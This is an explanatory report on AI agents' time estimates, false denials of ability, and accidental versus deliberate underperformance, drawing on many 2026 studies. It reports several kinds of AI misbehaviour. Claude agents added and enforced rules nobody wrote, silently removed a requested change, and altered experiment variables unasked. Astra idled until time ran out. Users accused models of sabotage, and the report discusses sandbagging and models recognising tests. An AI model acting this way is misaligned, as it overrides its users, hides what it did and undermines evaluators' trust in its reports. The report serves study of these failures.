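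Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from exam questions. Without those, the typical error after stripping was a factor of 1.4 to 2.0 for the three models. Longer jobs leave more steps in the record, so an agent can roughly estimate the time from how much has happened. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, the number of events in the record correlated slightly better with the true time than the agents' own reports did (0.91 versus 0.86 in Claude Code, and 0.52 versus 0.48 in Codex). According to the August post, the agents' reports still had a correlation of 0.4 with the true time after controlling for the length of the record, so the agents use more than length.

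On this account, agents should find idle time especially hard to estimate, because nothing happens for them to count. The post supports this with data from AI Village, a project where models have worked together on computers since April 2025. The agents judged durations accurately when timestamps were in view. Across 6,070 pauses in which a model had chosen to wait, the typical gap between its estimate and the actual time more than doubled.

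AI Village agents also copied each other's time estimates. When an agent had seen another model's estimate, its next guess was within 2 minutes of that estimate, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases where it hadn't seen one. Once, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 had passed. A second agent confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it. Agreement among several agents is therefore not much better evidence of a duration than one agent's estimate.

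The simple remedy is to give the agent a clock, which OpenAI did for Codex in June, according to *Time-Aware Agents* (2026). *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* (2026) explains that the harness can insert the current time after a set number of requests to the model, and the model can also check the time when needed. This should prevent mistakes like the one Cockayne saw, but a clock doesn't show how long a job that hasn't started will take.

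A model may also fail to act sensibly on the time even when it can see it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) tested whether models look something up again once enough time has passed for the old answer to be out of date. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65% for agreement with people's judgements. Prompt instructions did little for most models, though targeted training could help.

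A negotiation experiment separates losing track of time from being bad with deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models had to reach a deal before time ran out. GPT-5.1 closed 4% of deals when the models were told the total time only at the start, and 32% when every message included the time remaining. When the limit was set in turns, which a model can count in its context window, models closed nearly all deals. They evidently understand what a deadline requires, but they can't count seconds, and being told the time remaining only partly made up for that.

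### Asking an agent to work for an hour

Users also ask agents to work for a set time, for instance to keep improving something until a meeting ends. The main experiment in *AgentTime* asked agents to work on each task for the full time requested, with three lengths per task, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check a clock. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%.

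Fable 5.1 mostly worked until it considered the task done. When asked to spend sixteen times longer on the same task, it ran only 1.9 times longer, while Astra ran 12.1 times longer. On one chemistry question with a 75-second limit, Fable 5.1 thought for ten minutes before checking the time. It then wrote that it was checking to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes.

The researchers swapped the harnesses to see whether Codex was responsible for the difference. Fable 5.1 followed requested durations nearly as poorly in Codex as in Claude Code, and in Claude Code, Astra still followed them far better than Fable did, so most of the gap comes from the models. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models may learn to follow these requests by training on tasks with duration instructions, but they have no direct evidence for this.

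Stopping early usually didn't lower Fable 5.1's score. For each agent, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks, and it rose on only about a quarter. On one desktop task, however, Fable 5.1 scored only 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes but got full marks when asked to work for an hour. Astra's punctuality was also less useful than it looks, because in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify from the transcripts, the agent appeared to finish the task and then run a command that did nothing until the time was up.

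Hitting a requested time and forecasting how long a task will take are different skills, because an agent with a clock can hit a target without knowing how long the work needs. Astra typically missed a requested time by a factor of 1.18, but missed its own forecasts by a factor of 2.9.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The most serious worry is that an agent will reject a better plan because it overestimates how long the plan will take. Whether this happens depends on what the agent compares the estimate with.

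Suppose an agent can fix a bug with a patch in 2 minutes or by restructuring the code in 20. If all its estimates are three times too long, it will expect 6 minutes and 60. The restructuring still looks ten times slower, which is correct, so the error shouldn't change a choice that depends only on the ratio. But if the user needs the fix within half an hour, the agent will rule out the restructuring, even though it would take only 20 minutes. A low compression exponent would favour the restructuring, because with *b* = 0.2 it would look only 1.6 times slower than the patch.

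Human time estimates can distort a coding agent's decisions. If the agent estimates an hour for a patch and two weeks for restructuring the code, it has a good reason to choose the patch, or at least to ask permission before restructuring. A human programmer should ask before spending two weeks on the work, but an agent that could finish in 20 minutes would often do better to try it and show the result.

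The duration studies asked agents for estimates but did not test whether the agents used them to choose plans, so this harm remains an inference. A third copy of Anthropic's instructions, *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, contains a hint of it. It describes the model as able to help with ambitious tasks that would otherwise take too long, and tells it to defer to the user about whether a task is "too large to attempt". Anthropic would have had less reason to write this if Claude had never been reluctant to take on large tasks.

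The same copy tells the model to avoid giving time estimates. This spares the user a misleading number, but the model may still choose the smaller plan because of an estimate it no longer states. A user who sees "two weeks" in a plan can at least object. To test how much this matters, researchers could offer an agent two plans, one better but longer, and include measured durations from earlier agent runs in half of the trials. If the agent chose the better plan more often when given those durations, that would show its own estimates had been steering it toward the shorter plan.

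Agents that manage other agents face this problem repeatedly. Garikaparthi notes that they must decide whether to use a quick method or a slower specialist, and when to stop exploring, and that timing errors can compound when one manager calls another. The paper recommends against using the model's guesses for scheduling. Instead, the harness should time the work itself, log how long each kind of task has taken, and enforce its own time limits. A log also stays correct when the model or the hardware gets faster.

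### Promises to deliver later

A chat assistant may also promise to send a finished report tomorrow. A person would need that time, but in an ordinary chat the model runs only while it is producing a reply, so a user who waits until the next day will find no report. This is worse than when an agent overestimates the time but starts work anyway, because the work never begins, even though the model could often have written the report straight away.

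Under some harnesses, a promise such as "I'll have the results in ten minutes" can be accurate, provided a job is running and something will pass the results on. OpenAI's API has a background mode, in which the model generates a response while the user's program does other work. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes a separate feature that lets the model continue while a slow tool runs and receive the result in a later request, although the developer's program still has to run the tool and return its output. The harness has a list of running jobs, so it could check such a promise before the user sees it.

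## Models that deny abilities they have

A model that wrongly replies "I can't do that" doesn't even accept the task, unlike one that promises a report for tomorrow. A user with no reason to doubt the reply will give up or go elsewhere.

If a model says it has no search tool, can't see an uploaded file or has no access to notes from earlier chats, the harness's settings and logs show whether it is right. There is no such record for a skill, so the only test is to have the model try. One clear success shows that the model has the skill, unless it was a lucky guess. A failure is much weaker evidence, since the model might succeed after several attempts or with better instructions.

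### Three denials and the evidence against them

Sometimes a product denies an ability that it shows in other conversations. In one exchange that DeVrio and colleagues collected, Bing Chat wrote that it "cannot discuss anything about myself, my opinions or my rules". In others, it wrote that it didn't think Microsoft had made a mess of Bing, and that it thought it had a right to some privacy and autonomy. Bing Chat could evidently discuss itself and its opinions, but Microsoft had presumably told it not to.

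A second case comes from *List of Things LLMs Say They Can't Do* (Sebastian, 2024), a hobbyist's list of what Claude Opus, ChatGPT, Gemini and a small Microsoft model called Phi-3 described as beyond them or seemed trained to avoid. Most of Claude's entries are things it really can't do, such as tasting food or catching a cold. But they also include writing heartfelt poetry to cheer someone up, telling freeform stories with users, and describing imaginary worlds in vivid detail. Sebastian found that Claude would readily write example roleplay for a data file and objected only to taking part in the roleplay itself, which suggests it had the skill.

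This is weak documentation because Sebastian gives no transcripts. The way the list was made may also have produced some of the entries, since a model that has to name a very large number of things it can't do will run out of true ones. "Heartfelt" is ambiguous too, because Claude may have meant that it could write the poem but couldn't feel anything while writing it.

The best-measured case comes from a 2026 Tower of Hanoi study by Igbinedion and colleagues, in which models wrote that a solution was too long to write out. Some of the attempts containing this claim still ended in a complete, correct solution.

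### "Cannot" and "should not"

Bing Chat's refusal probably came from a rule, while the Tower of Hanoi refusals came from a wrong judgement about what was feasible. The distinction comes from *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024), which sorted refusals by whether the model should not or could not do what the user asked. The paper noted that earlier catalogues of refusals dealt almost entirely with harmful requests.

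| Group | Category | Reason for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Should not | Chain of command | The developer's system prompt forbids it |
| Should not | Legal compliance, including intellectual property | It would break the law |
| Should not | Information hazards | The information could cause harm |
| Should not | Privacy | It would expose somebody's personal details |
| Should not | NSFW | The content would be sexual, violent or otherwise offensive |
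| Cannot | Modalities | The model lacks the channel, for example to produce images |
| Cannot | Skills | The model isn't good enough at the task |
| Cannot | Invalid premise | The request is contradictory or makes no sense |
| Cannot | Missing information | The event is too recent, nobody knows the answer, the training data lacked it, or the user left something out |

The groups can overlap. If a user asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model can't make one and also shouldn't.

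Von Recum and colleagues then collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets that developers use for post-training. GPT-4o proposed a label for each, and one of eight people checked it. More than half of the refusals (4,894) came from a single collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and another 884 from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. A developer who trains a new assistant on this material is therefore training it on older assistants' refusals, including any that no longer apply.

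Many of the refusals gave no reason at all, which made them hard to classify. Four people independently labelled 501 of them, and von Recum and colleagues measured how well each person agreed with the majority using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is how much the labels actually disagree and *D*ₑ is how much they would disagree by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four people scored between 0.50 and 0.61. All four chose the same single category in only 27% of cases, and in about 10% they used four or more categories between them.

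These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers picked the 501 refusals for variety, which favours odd ones, and many of the mix-ups they describe are between similar categories, such as events that are too recent and facts missing from the training data. People may agree much better on whether a refusal is a "cannot" at all. Even the best language model matched the majority label only 52% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

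The larger gap for this report is that von Recum and colleagues classified the reasons for refusals without testing whether those reasons were true. Their example for "skills" is a model that declines a hard calculation because it knows it can't do it, which assumes the model is right about what it can do. If a model says it can't draw, their scheme puts the refusal under "modalities" whether or not the model has an image tool.

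### How a rule comes to sound like an inability

This confusion is easy to make in English because "can't" can mean either "unable to" or "not allowed to." A bank clerk who says they "can't" tell you another customer's balance may have it on the screen. Even von Recum and colleagues describe a prohibition as an inability when they define a legal refusal as one due to the model "not being able to carry out the instruction" because it would be illegal.

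Their sample dialogues have the same wording. The reply to a user who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting is "I can't help with that", and the reply to one who asks how to create a dangerous virus is "Sorry, I can't help with that." Real chatbots wrote this way too. In the collection by DeVrio and colleagues, GPT-4 apologises that it "won't be able to help" with a request. Claude 2 writes that it "cannot recommend unsafe or unethical actions", which is equally idiomatic but explains the objection.

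Post-training puts little pressure on models to correct this. If a grader checks only that the assistant declined, "I can't" scores as well as "I won't", and may score better because it sounds more polite and gives the user less to argue with. A model trained on thousands of such replies learns to say "I can't" without learning whether it means inability or unwillingness.

When a model refuses a request by saying "I can't", the wording is harmless as long as everyone understands it to mean "I'm not allowed to". But if the user asks why, the model has to continue from its own words, and a natural continuation is to cite a lack of ability, such as a missing feature. The user may then look for a setting that doesn't exist. This account of how the false explanation arises is a conjecture, but a developer could test it by having a model refuse the same request with "I can't" in half of the conversations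 and "I'm not allowed to" in the other half, then asking it why each time.

### Few of these denials are human

Most false denials of tools probably repeat the disclaimers of older AI systems rather than human limitations. Bing Chat's refusal to discuss its opinions is consistent with post-training or the developer's instructions. The origin of Claude's entry about poetry is less clear. Many people say they can't write poems, so human text may have contributed, but the surrounding entries list things machines lack, which suggests trained disclaimers. Early rules for dialogue systems forbade claims to emotions so that a chatbot wouldn't say it was sad. A model trained on such rules could easily overgeneralise from having no feelings to being unable to write about them.

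Only the Tower of Hanoi refusals look like a misattributed human limit, which affects the choice of remedy. A developer can deal with outdated disclaimers by removing old chatbot transcripts from the training data or adding correct descriptions of the current tools. Neither change would do much about a model that treats a long answer as impractical because a person would find it impractical to write.

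### What models know about themselves

A model with accurate knowledge of itself and its abilities would make fewer of these mistakes. *Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset to test for this knowledge, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some are about the model's own traits, and a system that imitates human writing might answer these as a person would. Others require the model to recognise its own writing, predict its own output, or tell whether a prompt comes from a test or ordinary use.

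All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, fell far short of people on some tasks. Chat models outperformed their base models, although they had no such advantage in general knowledge. This suggests that models get much of their information about themselves from post-training. It also fits the persona selection model, which predicts that human answers persist wherever post-training doesn't cover the subject.

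Those models are long out of date, and newer ones have become better at recognising tests in particular. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's automated audits. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores how far awareness of being tested shaped what the model did. The share of transcripts that scored high was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

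This does not show that newer models also know their abilities better. A model can recognise a test from clues in the conversation, such as an implausible company name, but the conversation contains no comparable clues about whether the model can speed up a particular program. To judge that, it would need some record of how it had done on similar work, and Blandfort and Pawar found in 2026 that models predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted that of capable AI agents in general.

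Researchers interviewed Mythos 5.2 about its welfare, and some of its answers repeated text from the internet about Anthropic's welfare measures almost word for word, according to Anthropic's system card for the 5.2 models (quoted in Breunig, 2026, *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*). A model's self-reports about its abilities can also come from text it has picked up this way, including text written about a model two years older.

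### Claude and AI research, November 2026

Some inability is real, though, and users can have trouble telling what causes it. On November 24, 2026, Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models used for machine-learning research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that many Reddit users described the same experience and broadly suspected Anthropic of holding back competitors.

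KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a developer who offered as evidence a comparison between a model that Claude had looked after for 24,000 training steps and one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. The developer also had Gemini audit some other projects, and Gemini reported "active decisions" by Claude to slow the tools down. But two training runs can differ in many ways, and an AI auditor can't determine from slow code alone why Claude wrote it.

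Users had reason to be suspicious, because when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it weakened the model's help with some AI research without notifying the users affected. The triggers included designing pre-training pipelines, distributed training systems and machine-learning chips, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's system card disclosed that such safeguards existed. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, later said the unannounced weakening lasted for the first two days after the launch. The company apologised at the time for making "the wrong tradeoff".

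Under those safeguards, asking Fable 5 about its own ability would have been nearly useless. One of the methods was a steering vector, a change to the model's internal activity like the ones in Anthropic's emotion study. Steering leaves no trace in the context window, so the model could have written that it had done its best, and nothing in the conversation would have contradicted it.

Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is different, because the limit comes from training and the company doesn't weaken the model's abilities while it is serving users. The launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which Breunig quotes at length, says Anthropic held back the skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In those areas, Fable 5.2 performs about as well as the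 less capable Opus 5.5. Anthropic says the change did not affect agentic coding or more traditional machine-learning research. For a few topics, Anthropic passes the request to Opus 5 and tells the user.

If that is right, Fable 5.2 can fairly say, "I'm not especially good at this kind of kernel work." This isn't sandbagging, because a model can't withhold a skill it never acquired. Fable 5.2 is more likely to overestimate its ability at kernel work, since it is excellent at most programming, unless Anthropic has also trained it to recognize this exception.

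Results from outside tests are mixed on how far the weakness extends. Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than the Chinese model GLM-5.3. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this mainly on the model's strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly, along with information from Anthropic. METR tested an early version, so the released model may be weaker, but the result is evidence against a broad loss of research skill.

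A limit on kernel work wouldn't explain all the complaints. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, accused Claude of secretly adding rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and of sabotaging a model for estimating IQ. Based on Kozloski's account, Pearl describes an agent that seemingly agreed to add the race policy, later removed it because of a rule it had made for itself, and didn't report the change. Arbus calls this "overcaution", in which Claude gets too attached to its own rules during long tasks, and advises users to have Claude review and delete them. If so, Claude was following a prohibition that neither the user nor the developer wrote. An agent that rereads such a rule in its notes a few hours later may be unable to tell that it wrote the rule itself.

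Breunig proposes a more ordinary explanation for the research complaints. Current models make many decisions without asking, which can ruin an experiment. During some unusual experiments Breunig ran, Claude would take a passing remark as an instruction and change several variables before the next run without saying so. GPT and GLM models did similar things, as did models whose safety training had been removed. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem. This is hard to explain as deliberate sabotage, at least in Breunig's case, because a model trying to ruin the experiments would not stop when reminded of proper method.

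If a model admits to sabotage when a user is angry, the admission is no better as evidence than a flat "I can't". Schirano said that Claude would admit to "a mistake" without explaining it. Breunig notes that a model will nearly always apologise to an angry user, even after good work, and suggests pretending to be annoyed to test this.

A controlled test could distinguish a missing skill from withheld help. Someone could give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same kernel tasks, score the results automatically, and vary only whether the prompt says the code is for a language model or a weather simulation. If the skill is missing, each model should score about the same under both descriptions. If Claude or Anthropic is withholding help with AI research, Fable 5.2's scores should drop when the prompt mentions a language model. When Breunig wrote on November 27, the accusers had published screenshots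 and anecdotes, but no full transcripts or repeatable experiments.

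## Do models perform worse when they play a less able speaker?

Giving Claude the same kernel task under two descriptions could show whether it lacks a skill or withholds it. A model can also score low because it is writing as a character who lacks a skill the model has. That would be accidental sandbagging, and it assumes that a model does worse when it plays somebody with human limits, which researchers have been testing since 2023.

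### Small children describing cars

In *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) asked models how they would respond if they were a 4-year-old, a car mechanic or some other person. They used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model.

The largest effect came from a task about cars. ChatGPT described each of 196 types of car in 45 words, and the researchers removed the car's name from the text. An image-recognition program then matched photographs to the descriptions. The program matched about 4% correctly when ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old and 54.9% when ChatGPT wrote as a 20-year-old.

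ChatGPT followed the prompt to answer as a 2-year-old would, and it scored lower because such an answer doesn't help tell one sedan from another. The lower score therefore doesn't seem to show a loss of ability.

A gambling task is better evidence, because imitating a child does not directly require gambling badly. Vicuna chose between two slot machines for ten rounds and could see its earlier winnings. Its average reward rose with the role's age up to 20 (regression coefficient 0.17), with no significant trend from 20 to 60. In the younger roles, it was slightly more likely to try the machine it knew less about, as children are. The role therefore affected the model's choices as well as its vocabulary.

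Salewski and colleagues also gave Vicuna a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model scored best when playing an expert in the subject being tested, less well as an expert in a neighbouring field, and worst as an expert in something unrelated. In high school macroeconomics, it scored close to chance even as an expert, presumably because it had learned too little about the subject for any role to help.

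None of these comparisons includes a run without a role, as Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Principled Personas*. The exam did include neutral roles such as "student" and "average person", but these are still human roles. The results therefore show that performance differs between roles, but they can't show how far a role lowers a model's performance below its usual level.

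### Failing a test that most five-year-olds pass

In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would fail a test it could pass. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. In one version of the test, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves the chocolate to a drawer. The parent asks where Maxi will look for it. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, because they don't take into account that Maxi didn't see his mother move it. Most children answer correctly by four and a half.

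Both models generally gave more correct answers, in more complex language, as the simulated child got older. But they did not always perform like real children. GPT-4 usually got the Maxi question right even when playing a one-year-old.

Some of the prompts never stated an age, and instead gave the model about 100 lines of real conversation between a parent and a child before the test. Milička and colleagues report that the models picked up the child's level from the way the child talked. These prompts are the part of the study most relevant to accidental sandbagging, because they didn't tell the model what level of ability to show. But the paper is inconsistent about how well they worked. Milička and colleagues call them the most effective kind of prompt in the discussion, but in the abstract they list them among those where GPT-4 was too accurate.

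In another kind of prompt, the model first explained the theory behind the test and then played the child. One simulated two-year-old answered "Cupboard!", which is correct. The model apparently meant the answer to be wrong, since it added in a note that a child so young would expect Maxi to look where the chocolate was last left.

The word "downplay" in the paper's title suggests that the model knows the answer and hides it. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) calls the title a "semantic shortcut" and offers an alternative, which says only that models can simulate entities with various cognitive abilities. The alternative is safer because a simulated toddler who says "drawer" may not be hiding the right answer.

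Milička and colleagues concluded that if a model reproduces human imperfections when it plays a human, asking it to act as a human expert will never produce better than human work. Since developers model the Assistant largely on human professionals, this would make accidental sandbagging nearly universal. Newer experiments give little support to a claim this strong.

### Current models make poor ten-year-olds

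*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compares six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 2,359 pupils in grades 4 to 6 on a reading test for Norwegian schoolchildren. Balog and Bakken told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old would, and added that the student "may not always answer correctly".

The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5%, and the two that also received the prompt in Norwegian did about as well. Balog and Bakken don't report scores without the role, but since no score can exceed 100%, playing a child can't have lowered any model's score by more than 4.4 points, or Gemini 3.7 Flash's by more than 1.5.

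The researchers then gave two of the models a more direct prompt, describing a below-average reader who answers about two in three questions correctly. The prompt had little effect on one model. The other did worse, as instructed, but its scores still didn't match the pattern of real pupils' scores.

Taking information away from the models lowered their scores far more reliably than describing a child with a poor memory did. In this version, the model read the text and wrote down at most four facts, and the harness then removed the text, so the model had to answer from its notes. The gap between the model's average score and the pupils' average fell from 28.7 points to 12.9 for GPT-5.4, and from 28.5 to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

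One explanation, from *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), is that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so expert habits still shape its reasoning when it plays a novice. *StudentSim* (2026) calls the result a "competence paradox", in which the model's training in reasoning and helpfulness overrides the description of a weak student.

A model playing a less able speaker can still show more ability than the role allows. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils for trainee teachers. Each pupil had a profile, a detailed list of what it knew and got wrong, and the paper analysed 130 conversations in which a pupil broke its profile. The most common fault was showing knowledge or methods the pupil wasn't supposed to have, which made up 66.9% of the violations in a lesson on subtraction.

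The researchers then replayed the moments where pupils had shown too much ability. GPT-5.3, which had played the original pupils, broke the subtraction profile again 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 70% to 90% of the time when also given the earlier conversation. More capable models generally broke it less often, but in Balog and Bakken's test the most capable model played a child least convincingly.

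The difference may come from the instructions. Xu and colleagues' profiles describe particular mistakes, such as a faulty way of subtracting, and a better model can follow such a description more exactly. "A typical 10-year-old" doesn't specify any mistakes. If this is right, a capable model will reproduce a limit only when it is fairly specific. An ordinary chat or coding session usually supplies only vague associations with being human, which should then do little to lower the model's accuracy. The comparison between models is rough, though, because the replayed moments were ones where GPT-5.3 had already failed, which makes GPT-5.3 look worse than the others.

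### Names, colours and cardiologists

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the comparison that Salewski and colleagues had left out. They gave nine open models 27 sets of questions on factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with and without a role. Across all the models, each step up in the role's education added 0.7 percentage points to the score. There are five steps from "uneducated" to graduate level, so the difference between the lowest and highest levels is about 3.5 points. Scores followed the order of education most clearly in the largest Llama and Gemma models. Smaller models and the whole Qwen family mostly showed no significant relation between the two.

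Irrelevant details sometimes had a much larger effect. The researchers told a model its name, such as Gustavo, or its favourite colour, such as green, and in the worst cases its score fell by almost 30 points. That figure overstates the typical effect, because it comes from the most harmful of a dozen names or half a dozen colours. Such drops still make it harder to show that a role's human limits lower performance. If a model does worse after reading "You are an exhausted clerk", the cause might be the exhaustion or just the extra sentence. A fair test also needs a role of the same length that implies nothing about ability.

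Expert roles can lower performance too. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role. It ran each request with and without the role, adding rules that a program could check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. All eight models followed these rules less often with the role, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

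The roles also helped some models. On the study's measure of expert depth, four Qwen models improved by nearly 20 points and GPT-5.4 by 7.7. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve in depth, and it lost 4.6 points in factual correctness.

A cardiologist is not a less able speaker, so lower ability in the role can't explain why the models broke the rules. Perhaps a model playing a cardiologist writes the way cardiologists do, which includes using commas. If so, the role and the user's instructions have conflicting effects on the text. Some real cases of underperformance could happen the same way, without the model representing itself as limited.

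### When nobody assigns the role

All of these experiments gave the model a person to play, either by naming the person or by supplying a transcript. Sandbagging is accidental only when the model adopts a limit that nobody asked for. A model that answers badly after being told to answer like a child is following instructions, so its answers don't tell us whether a coding agent will start working like a tired programmer because its session has run long.

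There is some evidence that models add human traits without being told to. In *The Assistant Axis* (Christina Lu and others, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human identity as soon as it was given a role, such as a researcher who gathers and evaluates sources. When asked directly, it could still answer that it was both a large language model and an engineer. It denied being a language model after the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the pattern associated with the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same study found that emotional conversations can cause a similar drift without this intervention. These findings concern who the model says it is and how it behaves, so they don't show whether it also gets worse at its work.

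In one case that Marks and colleagues mention, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote as if it were panicking while playing Pokémon, though nobody had asked it to. Its reasoning tended to be worse at those times. But, as with the worried Tower of Hanoi attempts, a game that is going badly could cause both the panicked writing and the worse reasoning.

The best evidence for accidental sandbagging is still Claude Sonnet 4.5's false belief that it was running out of room in its context window, which need not have involved a human role. So there is fairly good evidence that false beliefs can cause accidental sandbagging, but only weak evidence that roles can. A role can change a model's choices, but the effects on accuracy in current models are small or inconsistent unless the prompt describes the mistakes to make. No experiment has shown a model taking on a less able role without being prompted to and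 scoring lower as a result.

### The winter break hypothesis

In December 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers and leaving code unfinished. One proposed explanation was that the model had learned from human text that people slow down in December. This would have been a clear case of a model imitating a human limit without being asked to, since the only cue was the date.

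Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when the date it is given is in December. Using the API, Lynch collected 477 answers to the same coding task with a system prompt that gave the date as May, and another 477 with one that gave it as December. The average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. In a t-test, which compares two averages, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was less than one in four million.

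Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that a t-test assumes normally distributed data, and the lengths of ChatGPT's answers don't fit that assumption. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Arawjo ran a more suitable test and found no significant difference. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing Lynch's result.

The objection to the t-test is weaker than it sounds. With 477 answers in each group, the averages will be close to normally distributed even if the individual lengths are not, unless a few answers are extremely long or short. The trouble with replication is more serious, although a replication also has to be large enough to detect the gap. Lynch's figures imply a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, so a replication would need roughly 140 answers for each date to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

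Even a solid result would have been weak evidence that the model was taking a winter break. Lynch compared only two months on one task and measured length, which is a poor guide to whether the code worked. If the model had learned to do less during holidays, its answers should also be shorter in late December than in early December, and perhaps shorter in August. A model that responds to any change in its prompt, even a different favourite colour, could also produce a difference between two arbitrary months.

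OpenAI responded to the complaints on X that December, saying that it had not updated the model since November 11, that any laziness was unintentional, and that it was looking into a fix. It did not endorse the seasonal explanation. As CIO Dive notes, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had reported in July that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become significantly worse at some tasks, so users had also seen unexplained declines in summer.

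No good evidence has ever supported the hypothesis. It was reasonable to test, because anyone with API access could check its prediction in an afternoon. But even if Lynch was right, the date would have explained only a 5% difference in length.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Users complained about Claude Code in March and April 2026. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said the firm had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. An executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." The developer eventually published the causes of the problems.

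Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes the three changes that Anthropic blamed for the decline. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make the tool respond faster. On March 26, it released an update with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning mid-session. On April 16, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. The instruction measurably reduced the quality of the code, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later.

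Claude's behavior changed because of a setting, a bug and an instruction. Without this information, a user could easily have described Claude as lazy, then forgetful, then curt, and the theory that it was imitating a weary programmer from its training data would have fitted all three. The forgetfulness was a real limit, though. If Claude had written in late March that it couldn't recall its earlier reasoning, it would have been right, because the harness had discarded that reasoning.

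Outsiders could have found a clue by sending the same task directly to the model through the API. Anthropic says the API was unaffected throughout, so the task should have gone as well as before. That result would have suggested that the problem was in the product around the model, before anyone turned to theories about the model's character.

Users had little reason to believe Anthropic in the meantime. According to Nolan, its early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The later account is more credible because it gives dates and specific changes that match the complaints, though it still comes from Anthropic.

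### Telling accidental from deliberate underperformance

A wrong answer looks the same whatever caused it. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a character in a story who states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe the claim too, or may have a purpose outside the story, such as sending a coded message to a reader. Similarly, a language model's wrong answer may come from playing a less able role, from a real lack of knowledge, or from an aim unrelated to playing the character well.

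Evaluators can tell these causes apart better by changing the conditions than by reading the answer, because a different change should improve the result for each cause.

| Cause of the poor result | Change that should improve it |
|---|---|
| A fault in the harness | Running the same task without that harness |
| A false belief about a limit | Giving the model the correct information |
| A less able role | Removing the role, or replacing it with a neutral one |
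| Deliberate underperformance | Removing whatever reason the model has to do badly |
| A missing skill | Further training, or better tools |

An evaluator can test whether underperformance is accidental or deliberate by separately varying the model's role and the consequences of its score over many runs. If the role causes the underperformance, the model should do badly whenever it plays that role, whether or not the score has consequences. Deliberate underperformance serves a purpose, so it should depend on what the model has been led to expect from a good or bad result.

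A model's written reasoning can help explain its answer when it mentions a reason, as it did for the two-year-old and the cupboard. Reasoning that mentions no role proves little, since a model can adopt one without commenting on it. An explanation given afterwards is even weaker evidence, as o3's excuses about its lost prime number showed.

These checks can also give mixed results. Removing a role changes the prompt in other ways, and a prompt can contain both a role and a reason to do badly, for example by describing a junior employee who will get extra work for finishing early. If performance improves after one change, that is evidence for a cause, but an evaluator would also want to see performance drop again when the change is undone.

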